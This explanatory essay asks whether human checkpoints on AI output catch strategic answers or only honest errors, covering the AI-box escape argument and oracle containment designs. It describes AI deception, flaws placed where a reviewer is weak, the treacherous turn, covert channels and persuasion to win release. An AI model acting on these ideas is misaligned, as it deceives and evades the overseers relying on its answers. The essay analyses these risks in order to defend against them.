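# Whether human mediation of AI output guards against strategic answers or only honest errors

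## What a human checkpoint is and the kinds of error it meets

Many AI systems produce only text or computer code, which a person reads before deciding whether to believe it, run it or pass it on. That person is the *mediator*, and the decision point is the *checkpoint*. Organisations put people at checkpoints mainly because AI systems make mistakes and a competent reader catches many of them. Writers on AI safety have also discussed the arrangement as a way to use much more capable machines. They call an AI that affects the world only by answering questions an *oracle*, and the hope is that whoever reads its answers will stop the bad ones. But if an oracle has aims of its own, its answers may be worded to fit what the mediator is likely to believe or overlook, and it is not obvious that the skill she uses to find slips in a chatbot's letter would help her much.

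Two invented examples show what a human mediator does. A tenant asks a chatbot whether she can leave her flat before the lease ends, and reads the reply before she writes to her landlord. A programmer asks for a script that removes duplicate customer records, and reads the script before he runs it. His habits are ordinary, and a participant in the study *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) described much the same routine: going through the code, following the workflow and function calls, checking how it handles parameters, and running it locally before deploying it.

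### Prose and code

Prose takes effect only through what its reader believes. If the tenant does not believe the reply, nothing happens to her lease, and she has seen every word that could influence her. But she cannot weigh an argument without exposing herself to it. The programmer's beliefs matter only until he starts the script. The computer then carries out every instruction, including the lines he skimmed and a branch that runs only on the last day of the month. So while the tenant's check fails when she comes to believe something false, the programmer's can fail because of a line he never thought about.

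Neither of them can see what is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling court decision left out of the draft. A lawyer can look up the citation, but nothing in the draft points to the missing decision, so she finds it only by redoing the research the tool was meant to save her. The tenant is in the same position if the reply correctly describes her right to leave early but omits the fee for doing so, because she could compare each sentence with her lease and find no mistake.

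People also struggle to read all the code that AI tools produce. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, AI tools that run commands and open files as they write code. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' output, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Developers often also have to approve an agent's actions before it takes them, which is a second kind of checkpoint. A command can delete data and a file read can expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These figures are self-reported, come from a sample that was not intended to be representative, and do not measure how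 much harm resulted. They do show that people who check an agent's code may not closely check the actions it takes while writing it.

A reviewer's care also varies with the task. Several participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* acknowledged that review is stricter for code headed for production than for internal or experimental work, though an experimental script with access to live customer records can also delete them.

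### Three ways to get the same wrong answer

Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that she must give one month's notice, but the lease requires two. This wrong answer could have come about in three ways.

The system may simply have mixed up two types of lease. This is an *honest error*, a wrong answer that is not shaped by what the mediator will notice or believe. The word "honest" does not describe the system's character, and an honest error can still be hard to find. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports programmers' complaints that AI code is so clean and idiomatic that reviewers take the polish as a sign of safety. Mistakes in such code are still honest errors if the system writes everything in the same polished style, right or wrong, because it has not fitted them to the reviewer.

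Training can produce errors that human checkers miss, without anyone intending it. Developers commonly refine language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate the model's outputs, the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. Raters can mark down only the errors they notice, so training removes obvious errors and leaves subtle ones in place, or even encourages them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call this *unintended sophistry*, meaning wrong answers that became more convincing because training rewarded human approval, without any developer intending it. In their pilot study, people checked a program by writing 2.4 simple tests on average. Such a checker would approve a program that works on simple inputs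 and breaks on hard ones as readily as a correct program. After Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards of this kind, their evaluators accepted more wrong answers than before.

The remaining possibility is that the chatbot runs on the landlord's website, under instructions to keep the flats rented, and gives the shorter notice period so that the tenant will give notice too late. That is a *strategic answer*, one chosen for its effect on the mediator or the world rather than for its accuracy. The aim here came from the landlord, but it could also have come from the system's training. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defines deceit so that the objective may originate inside or outside the system. The source of the aim makes little practical difference to the tenant.

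The words on the screen are identical in all three cases. The cases differ in what selected the flaw, which the output alone may not reveal. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a machine that flips two coins. One coin determines whether the machine will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it will admit the trade to the user. In a quarter of runs the machine trades and denies it, which looks exactly like a cover-up. This report counts that denial as an honest error because nothing in the mechanism picked it for its effect on anybody.

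A better test is to change the checking and see whether the error changes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a belief about how his opponent will react, and would play differently if that belief changed. Suppose the chatbot learns that the tenant looks up notice periods. An honest error remains. Unintended sophistry also remains, and would change only after a new round of training with stricter raters. A strategic answerer drops the false notice period and looks for something she does not check.

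This test is hard to apply in practice. Smith and colleagues argue that it requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals that researchers can seldom establish with confidence. Others avoid the problem by defining deception by its effects rather than by intent. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows from research on animal behaviour and counts as deception a misrepresentation that can cause the recipient to behave in some way, typically to the deceiver's benefit. *AI Deception* (2025) also works from effects, and separates deception from hallucination, in which the system produces unfounded content but gains nothing from the receiver's actions. For someone at a checkpoint, the useful question is narrower: does the location of the flaw depend on how she checks? By that measure, unintended sophistry is more like strategy than accident.

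### Strategic answers that are true

A strategic answer need not be false. The landlord's chatbot could list three real drawbacks of moving out and leave out the tenant's right to a refund. Psychologists call using true statements to create a false impression *paltering*. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of distortion in language models, draws on their work and on older studies of how emphasis and order sway readers. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested an AI that was told to argue for a conspiracy theory and to use only accurate information. The accuracy instruction weakened the effect considerably, but belief in the conspiracy still rose, apparently because the AI stressed suggestive facts and omitted their context. A mediator who checks statements one at a time has no obvious way to catch this.

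It is less clear how often persuaders mislead people without saying anything false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) covers persuasion by both humans and language models. The persuader made misleading statements but no false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, which suggests that a fact-checker would have had at least one false statement to catch in most conversations with misleading content. However, the judges who labelled the statements agreed less about what was misleading than about any other category, so the true number could well be higher.

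Giving an answer can also make it true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, set up a toy market in which investors and customers react to an oracle's forecast. A company ends up with 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of whatever profit the oracle predicts. If the company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low. If the oracle predicts 10.5 instead, the company makes 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, and the forecast is correct. An oracle that aimed to raise this company's profit could therefore predict 10.5, and a mediator who later compared the forecast with the accounts would conclude that the oracle forecasts very well.

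### Scattered flaws and placed flaws

Security engineers have long distinguished accidents from attacks. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts reliable programs, which must withstand random faults, with secure ones, which must withstand an intelligent opponent who wants them to fail at the worst possible time. He took the image from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, which discusses protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users. A protocol may have only two to five messages, few enough for anyone to read closely, yet people kept finding flaws in well-known ones years after publication. Anderson and Needham attribute this to an opponent who can alter the messages at will.

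The same thing happens at a human checkpoint. In an invented example, a mediator checks 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. The wrong answers contain ten kinds of flaw, such as wrong dates or missing exceptions, with five flaws of each kind. She catches 95% of the flaws in eight kinds (38 of 40) and 20% in the other two (2 of 10), so she stops 40 of the 50 wrong answers. Her *false approval rate*, the share of wrong answers she approves, is 20%. Of the 10 wrong answers that pass, 8 have flaws of the two kinds she rarely catches.

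Now suppose an answerer chooses where the flaws go. It still gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000, but all 50 are of the two kinds she is weak at catching. She catches 10 and approves 40. Her skill and the number of flaws haven't changed, but her false approval rate has risen from 20% to 80%. A trial on scattered flaws, however large, would not have revealed this risk if it reported only the average.

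The answerer has to know which kinds of flaw the mediator is weak at catching. If it guessed wrong and put everything where the mediator catches 95%, only two or three flaws would pass. It also gains little unless the mediator's skill varies widely across the kinds of flaw, which an overall catch rate does not reveal. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's judgements of teaching videos caught 51% of planted false positives and 40% of planted false negatives, or 44% overall. Making every error a false negative would have raised the share that slipped through from 56% to only 60%.

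Models of review often leave out the strategic placement of errors. *Queue & AI* (2026), which analyses how AI assistance can slow down a workflow, assumes that errors are not strategically placed and that more review effort makes an error less likely to escape. It treats deliberate evasion as a separate case. A branch of game theory starts with that case. In *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) begin with an ordinary statistical test, such as one an inspector might apply to a factory's records of its materials, and point out that it becomes a game once the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation. The inspector then has to consider how the other side will respond when she chooses her checks.

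Training for approval can cause some of the same shift even if the system isn't answering strategically. Suppose a developer trains the next version of the system to imitate the answers that the mediator approved, which include all 950 correct ones and 10 wrong ones. About 1% of the training answers are then wrong, compared with 5% before her review. But 8 of those 10 errors are of the kinds she is weak at catching. If the new system makes errors in the same proportions, she will catch only 35% of them, down from 80%. Reinforcement learning may cause a larger shift than imitation, because it pushes a model towards whatever wins approval. On questions too hard to answer correctly, that may mean more errors of these kinds.

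### One attempt or many

Even a 20% chance of catching a flaw is useful when the AI has to risk it repeatedly. If the AI tries to get ten flaws past the checker, and each check is independent of the others, it has about an 11% chance (0.8<sup>10</sup>) of never being caught. On average, it gets four flaws through before the checker catches one. Even this weak check would probably expose a plan that needs dozens of separate deceptions.

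Independence is a generous assumption, though. The 20% figure might mean that the mediator notices one flaw in five more or less at random. It might also mean that one mediator in five knows about this kind of flaw and always catches it, while the other four never do. In that case, ten attempts on the same mediator have an 80% chance of all going uncaught, the same chance as a single attempt. And catching a flaw exposes a strategy only if the mediator recognises the flaw as more than a slip. The tenant who finds a wrong notice period will most likely correct it and read on. If she becomes suspicious, she may start to read differently, which could matter a good deal. Some of the programmers in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* hold that reading code as if an adversary had written it reveals problems that a trusting read misses, though they base this on experience, not measurement.

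A weak check can expose a strategy that is used repeatedly and still miss a single attempt that does serious harm. If the check catches 20% of attempts, each one has an 80% chance of getting through, and a script that sends the customer database to an outside address can leak all of it in one run.

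## The argument that an oracle could get past the person who reads it

A script that leaks a customer database is a strategic answer only if the system that wrote it had some reason to leak the data and could tell which lines the programmer would skim. Around 2010, several philosophers and computer scientists argued that a sufficiently capable oracle could have both the reason and the skill. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) made the case at length in *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They considered an oracle much more intelligent than any person, held in an *AI box*, which means that it has no channel to the world except its conversation with people. In outline, the argument runs:

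1. The oracle has preferences about the world, and not only about giving correct answers.
2. It models people well enough to foresee how they will react to an answer.
3. Its answers change what people do.
4. The people who read the answers make mistakes, work in a hurry and can give in to temptation.
5. So the human is the weakest part of the system that confines the oracle.

Engineers can strengthen most parts of an AI box by removing the network cable, shielding the room and limiting how long the machine runs. But someone still has to read the oracle's answers for it to be of any use.

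Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that choosing selfless mediators would be no safer than choosing greedy ones, because the oracle could offer them a world without poverty or disease. A mediator who believes the offer will think that people are dying each day because she keeps the oracle confined, and the more she cares about them, the harder the offer is to refuse.

They still held that containing an oracle is a strictly simpler problem than making an unrestricted AI safe. They recommended physical confinement in every case, though they thought it insufficient by itself. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* likewise calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", though it lists traps, social engineering and dependence on the oracle as ways in which people remain vulnerable.

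The argument is incomplete because an oracle could have preferences without deceiving anyone to satisfy them. Suppose an oracle would gain 100 units of whatever it values if a false answer passed, and would lose 300 if the mediator caught it and had it shut down. Deception is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of passing, so a mediator who catches 30% of such answers would deter it. But if she merely corrects the mistake and reads on, as the tenant would, the oracle loses nothing by trying. And if one success would free it permanently, the gain might outweigh any penalty.

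Calling the reader the "weakest" part of the box also only compares her with the other parts. She could be the weakest part of a very strong box and still stop nearly everything, or she could be excellent while the network is badly configured.

### What Chalmers, Yampolskiy and Bostrom added

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, discussed running advanced AIs inside a simulated world, where people could watch their behavior before deciding whether to give them access to the real one. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, quotes him calling a truly leakproof version "impossible, or at least pointless". People gain nothing from a system they cannot observe, and once they observe it, information from inside is already affecting them.

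Chalmers also pointed out that the AI need not talk to anyone to get out. If it has access to human texts, it can work out what its observers hope to see and behave that way until they release it. This extends the third premise from the oracle's answers to anything about it that people can see. He therefore advised keeping information about people away from the AI as well. That would undercut the second premise, but it does not suit an oracle, which needs to know a lot about people to answer questions about medicine or law. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so the precaution comes too late for them.

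He was most confident about the most extreme case. He wrote that if a system as far beyond people as people are beyond mice could communicate with us and wanted to leave, it would. He argued briefly that such a system could reverse-engineer human psychology and find out which messages lead to release. He was more hopeful about earlier and weaker systems, and expected at least an initial period in which people could observe them without giving them control.

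Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, reported that researchers generally agreed nobody could keep an AI confined. He cited the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have almost two years to think while a master reads for one minute. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could eventually produce "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

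Yampolskiy's proposals were less absolute. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he treated confinement as an engineering problem and offered a protocol that might delay the harm while people benefited from the system. Years later, in *The AI containment problem*, he still thought long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. Holding out for a limited time is a much easier job for a mediator than holding out indefinitely. He also warned of covert channels, which send information through parts of a system that were never meant to carry any. An AI that controls a processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code, which a mediator would miss however carefully they read the answers.

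In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added a reason to distrust a good record. An AI that wants to escape, but understands that it is still too weak, has good reason to behave well until it can succeed. He called the later change of behaviour a *treacherous turn*. A mediator who finds a thousand answers excellent has learned something about the oracle's competence, but an oracle with hostile aims could have produced the same answers. The argument requires the system to recognise its own weakness and wait. A less capable predecessor might well try too early and give itself away, and people would then have some warning before they faced a system that could wait.

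### Whether an oracle needs to have aims

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, challenged the first premise, on which the rest of the argument depends, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, his 2012 critique of the organisation where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which he can follow, adjust by changing the settings, or ignore. It has no reason to trick him. Karnofsky called such a system a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent*. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only displays the calculation, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. He saw no reason why a much more intelligent system could not work the same way.

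Yudkowsky replied the following month, in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*, that Google Maps was a misleading example because routes are easy to judge. A driver cares about a few things, such as time and tolls, and the screen can show them all. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, and the machine has to select which to show. To select well, it needs an accurate model of what its user would object to, and building that model is a large part of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

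This is a good objection to the claim that tools are safe, but most of it concerns honest error. A planner that leaves out a terrible side effect because nobody told it the side effect mattered is not trying to deceive its user. Yudkowsky's point comes closer to describing strategic answers if the designers choose the planner's summaries by how readily users accept the plans. The designers are then partly selecting summaries for their effect on the reader, even though the planner doesn't want anything in the ordinary sense.

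Bostrom gave an example of what a search without aims can produce. Researchers used an evolutionary program to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, without giving it a capacitor, a component they thought such a circuit needed. The program found a design that worked, although the researchers first concluded on examining it that it shouldn't. The circuit was using the tracks on its board as an aerial to pick up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The program tried many designs and kept those that scored well, without any intent to deceive, and one of them worked for a reason its examiners had not thought to look for. If the score had measured the examiners' approval, the same process could have found designs that merely looked right to them.

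In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a different way to do without aims, which was to divide the work among many AI services, each with a bounded task. Yampolskiy notes that Drexler had earlier suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could study and use their outputs safely. Translation is Drexler's clearest example of a bounded task. A translation service could become far better than any human translator without acquiring a plan for the world, because each job ends when the text is finished and better translation does not require wider aims. Improving the services does not require wider aims either, since the system that develops a translator need not be the system that translates.

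The proposal is most convincing for tasks with clear limits. Someone who wants to read a foreign contract doesn't need an agent. But a company that wants to know how to beat its competitors over the next five years needs advice that covers money, people and politics, and any system that gives good advice on this has to reason about how people will respond. Drexler shows that a high level of skill doesn't require such broad aims, but he doesn't show that customers will be satisfied with services that lack them.

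Bengio and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to modern machine learning in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their proposed *Scientist AI* has one part that builds theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty. The system is trained to explain what it observes rather than to please or imitate people. This matters when a person checks the output, because a model that learns to imitate people learns their flattery and sales talk along with their knowledge. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as something a person wrote, perhaps for a reason, and would infer what state of the world best explains the writing.

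There are several objections to the claim that this would spare the mediator from strategic answers. The simplest is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program can query the predictor for which of several actions is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, and repeat. The owner supplies the goal without changing the predictor. Asked which wording would best persuade the mediator, even an entirely honest predictor will give a strategic answer for someone else to deliver.

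Another argument is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that systems which choose their own actions will outperform those that only advise, partly because they can choose what to look up, what to compute and what to learn from next. If he is right, developers who stay with pure predictors will fall behind. The spread of coding agents fits his expectation, though a predictor might have been able to do the same work more slowly.

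The third concerns verification. Developers can specify that training rewards only accurate explanation, but training selects for outputs, and quite different internal processes can produce the same output. A system with aims that also found accurate prediction useful would pass the same tests as one without aims. Bengio and colleagues' design makes such aims less likely by removing the rewards that would most obviously produce them. But a mediator who relied on that design would still be trusting the training rather than her own reading of the answers.

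An oracle that has aims need not have bad ones. Chalmers described two views of how intelligence relates to values. On the view he associated with Hume, a system can value anything, however intelligent it is. On the view he associated with Kant, some values are more rational than others, and a sufficiently rational machine might also be moral. Chalmers leaned towards the Humean view but was not certain. The oracle argument needs only the weaker claim that intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Even a mediator who accepts the Kantian view would want to know whether her oracle was sufficiently rational.

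### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system's answers may depend on their effects even if its designers ask only for accuracy. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, the oracle's profit forecast changed the company's profit, but only one forecast could be correct. Cases in which several forecasts could be correct are more troubling.

In a hypothetical case, an AI publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run within the month. If it publishes anything below 50%, depositors stay calm and the true chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 50% or more, they panic and the chance is 98%. Forecasts of 10% and 98% are therefore both exactly right, because publishing either one makes it the true chance of a run.

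They do not score equally well. A common way to score a forecast is to take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and square it. Lower scores are better. For a correct forecast *q*, the average score is

*q*(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*q*<sup>2</sup> = *q*(1 − *q*).

That gives 0.09 for the forecast of 10% and 0.0196 for the forecast of 98%. A forecaster selected for good scores will do better by announcing the run and so causing it, even if it has no preference about what happens to banks. Near-certain events are easier to predict, so a forecast that can make events near-certain will tend to score better.

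Whether this happens in practice depends on how the developers train the system. If they train it once on historical records, its forecasts had no effect on the outcomes, so training doesn't reward it for causing a run. If they publish its forecasts and regularly refit it to what happens next, it settles on one of the two correct forecasts, depending on where it starts. A forecast of 10% is followed by runs in 10% of months, so it stays at 10%. A forecast of 60% is followed by runs in 98% of months, so refitting moves it up to 98%. Neither procedure compares the two correct forecasts. But if the developers try out different ways of forecasting and keep whichever scores best after publication, they compare the two directly, and the 98% forecast scores better.

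As in the toy market, a mediator who checks the forecaster's record finds it excellent, because the forecasts helped produce the outcomes they predicted. To detect this influence, she would have to ask what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast. Some proposals for restricting an oracle's output aim to have the system answer that question.

The bank example also works only if people see the forecast and act on it. A weather forecast does not change the weather, and one person reading a market forecast privately seldom moves the market. The danger grows with the number of people who follow the same system, so it is greatest for the oracles that people trust most.

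### How far intelligence helps a persuader

The second premise is that the oracle models people well. Yampolskiy and Chalmers both cited Yudkowsky's role-played AI-box games as support, but much of the dispute is about what intelligence could achieve in principle.

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, put the sceptical case in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He argued that being much cleverer than another creature does not by itself give anyone control over it. He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could know everything about feline behaviour and still be unable to persuade a cat that did not want to go in.

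An oracle is also limited by what it knows about its reader. Vinge's prisoner has two years to think for every minute his master reads, but he learns nothing new about the master in that time. Once he has worked out everything the evidence supports, more thinking cannot tell him whether she slept badly or has recently quarrelled with her employer. If a person's response depends partly on such facts, even the best possible message will sometimes fail, and a mediator who recognises the manipulation may switch the machine off before it can try again.

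These are reasonable objections to Chalmers's claim that a sufficiently advanced AI will get out whenever it wants to. They are weaker against Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's argument, because the oracle could succeed with much less than the power to persuade anyone of anything.

Unlike the cat, which resists the carrier, the mediator is already inclined to accept what the oracle gives her. She asked the question, wants an answer and probably has a deadline, so the oracle doesn't have to overcome a settled refusal. A person can also lure a cat into a carrier with food, and the oracle likewise has a great deal that people want.

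An oracle may also have more than one mediator to try. If five organisations run copies of the same oracle, each with one mediator who has a 10% chance of giving way, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. This assumes that the five decide independently and none warns the others. An oracle that has spoken to thousands of people has also seen which kinds of message work on which kinds of reader, information that Vinge's prisoner lacked.

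An oracle that writes code may not need to persuade anyone. A programmer who skims past a harmful line has formed no belief about it, so a limit on how far beliefs can be shifted does not protect him. His safety depends on whether he can find the flaws the oracle writes, and the oracle's advantage in hiding flaws might keep growing with its ability even if its advantage in persuasion levelled off.

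The second premise is therefore most plausible in the modest form that a capable oracle could often predict what a given kind of reader will accept. We would need to measure how much better it would be than a human persuader. This form of the premise does not imply that every mediator would fail, and the argument does not depend on that.

### Opening the gate for profit

The argument so far assumes that the people in charge want to keep the oracle confined. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, pointed out that they may not. One careful group can contain its AI, but the benefit is limited if another group later builds one and deliberately releases it.

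The most obvious motive is money. Companies have long automated what they could, and an AI that runs part of a business works faster if it does not have to wait for someone to read each recommendation. A company that requires that review may lose to a competitor that does not. Sotala acknowledged that fear of expensive malfunctions could hold back established firms, but thought this would encourage start-ups to take the risk instead. He gave the example of algorithmic trading, in which firms trust software with enormous sums. Knight Capital lost $440 million to a software glitch in 2012, and the industry continued to trade by algorithm.

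A company's directors could read every answer perfectly, estimate every probability correctly and still decide to release a dangerous AI. Suppose the release would earn the company $100 million, with a 5% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, five times the profit. But if the company is worth $400 million and can lose no more than that, its own expected loss is only $20 million. Better mediators would not prevent the release, but liability rules or a regulator with the power to refuse it might.

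Sotala's other motives are less common but do not depend on deception either. Some people may come to think it wrong to confine a mind, or grow attached to an AI they made. A research team may be confident, rightly or wrongly, that its system is safe. Someone who is dying or losing a war may rationally prefer a small chance that the AI will save them to near-certain death. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) added criminals and terrorists to the list. Bostrom noted a related danger even when an oracle works as intended, because its honest answers give great power to whoever is allowed to ask the questions.

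An oracle that does have aims could use these motives without lying. Chalmers observed that people control the AI's access to the world and that many of the benefits of advanced AI may depend on granting that access. If an oracle gave excellent business advice, its owners would have a reason to let it act on that advice directly. The oracle would then no longer be confined to answering questions, but it would be hard to say whether it had manipulated its owners, because they would have judged the effect on their profits accurately.

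Human review can also remain in place without being an effective check. Sotala describes how people might formally remain in charge but lack the time, motivation or confidence to check what the AI recommends, especially after it has built up a reputation for being right. If a decision goes wrong, an official is easier to blame for overruling the machine than for following its advice. In 2012, Human Rights Watch described some missile-defence systems that gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala also cites robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust such a robot enough to fire wherever it points, arming it would only remove the formality of having a person pull the trigger.

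## Which checks hold in theory against an answerer that wants to mislead

A mediator is better placed to catch a misleading answer if she can test it without trusting the system that gave it. Soldiers who fire wherever a robot points can't do this, because they have no way to check the target. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised in 2012 that people should prefer questions whose answers they can check and understand, and whose consequences they can reverse. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take enormous skill, but anyone with a computer can multiply the factors and check that they give the original number. A shop that tries a recommended price for a week can go back to the old one.

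Multiplying the factors checks a proposed factorization whatever the oracle's aims. Reversing a decision helps only if somebody notices the harm in time, and an oracle could deliberately choose an explanation that is easy to understand but misleading.

### Limits on what an oracle can output

When the mediator cannot check an answer this directly, she can still restrict its form. If she allows only "yes", "no" and "unsure", each answer carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(3), or about 1.58 bits, which is too little to hold a persuasive speech or a hidden program. A bit is the information in one coin toss. But over twenty questions the oracle can produce 3<sup>20</sup> sequences of answers, about 3.5 billion, and if it plans ahead it can pick the one whose effect on people suits it best.

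*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists resetting the oracle after each question as a proposed way to prevent it from carrying out a long campaign of persuasion. Resetting erases the oracle's memory, but a capable oracle might still work out what an identical copy would have said earlier.

The number of bits in an answer is also a poor measure of the harm it can do. A general who asks whether the enemy will attack tonight can lose his army because of one false "no". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an oracle with restricted output can still manipulate people through the content of its answers.

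### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to take away the oracle's reason to manipulate. They assumed an arbitrarily intelligent system that maximises its reward, and supposed that at least one of its possible outputs would persuade people to release it. Switching it off before anyone reads its answer would make persuasion pointless, but it would also make accuracy pointless. Their *counterfactual oracle* keeps the incentive to be accurate:

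1. People ask for some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

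The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a score such as −(*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, which is highest on average when the oracle states its true expectation. Since only erased answers earn anything, the oracle does best by stating what it expects *F* to be if nobody reads the answer.

If nobody sees the forecast, the forecaster can't improve its score by announcing a bank run and so causing one. The chance of a run stays at 10%, so a forecast of 98% has an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.02<sup>2</sup> + 0.9 × 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.86, far worse than the 0.09 for a forecast of 10%.

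The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies in their toy market. Its error fell to zero on the erased forecasts but not on the ones people read, because publishing a forecast raised the company's profit to 1.3 times the predicted figure. Sometimes people want this kind of answer. A forecast of how many people a flood would kill if nobody heard the warning is a good reason to evacuate, but an investor who wants to know next year's actual profit gets the wrong number.

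The network also learned only from erased answers. If the system erases 1% of answers, it needs about 100,000 questions to get a thousand training examples.

The design also limits people to questions whose answers an automatic system can score. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment after an erasure. People must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might foresee the second question and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate.

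A more basic assumption is that the oracle cares about its reward, which training cannot guarantee. An oracle that wanted to get out for its own reasons might give a manipulative answer even though it would gain no reward from it.

### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks its answer from a list that people have judged safe. In their example, the list *L* contains the companies on a stock exchange and the question is which share will do best over the next week. People read the answer, act on it if they like, and wait for the result. If the chosen share comes in at rank *r*(*o*), the reward is

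*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies. With five companies, the best share earns 1, the second best earns 3/4 and the worst earns 0.

The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that each look harmless. Two oracles could also do this together. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If they cannot check the first half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both oracles released. Checking and rewarding the first half before starting the second oracle removes this opportunity.

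Because people read these answers, the oracle can still make them come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. They also suggest ways to judge less obvious answers, such as funding the research project the oracle picks as most promising alongside a randomly chosen one, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does.

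In their model, a safe list is one with no answer that leads to the oracle's release. Acting on a listed answer could still do harm. If the list contains three medicines and one would kill the patient, a hostile oracle needs less than two bits to kill him. So the mediator should list an answer only if she would be willing to act on it even when an enemy had chosen it. This is easy for a choice of restaurants, but when the stakes are high, a list that strict may leave out the options she most needs advice about.

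### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a mediator can sometimes rule out a false answer. A *formal proof* is a series of steps, each following from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. A computer program can check the steps one at a time, and because it does not have to find the proof, it can be small enough for experts to examine closely. If the program works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

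Computer algebra systems, which scientists use to solve equations, calculate answers without proving them. Sarma and Hay recommended integrating these systems with *theorem provers*, programs that help people construct formal proofs and check each step. They worried that a more general AI might exploit defects in a computer algebra system to manipulate its user. If the algebra system mishandles one type of equation, an honest AI will occasionally run into the fault, but a strategic AI could steer the calculation towards it.

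Sarma and Hay note that writing a formal proof is often harder than the most rigorous ordinary mathematics, so engineers mostly use formal proofs for critical software and for hardware in which a mistake would be expensive. An AI could do much of this work, and nobody would need to trust it, because a proof checker would reject any invalid step.

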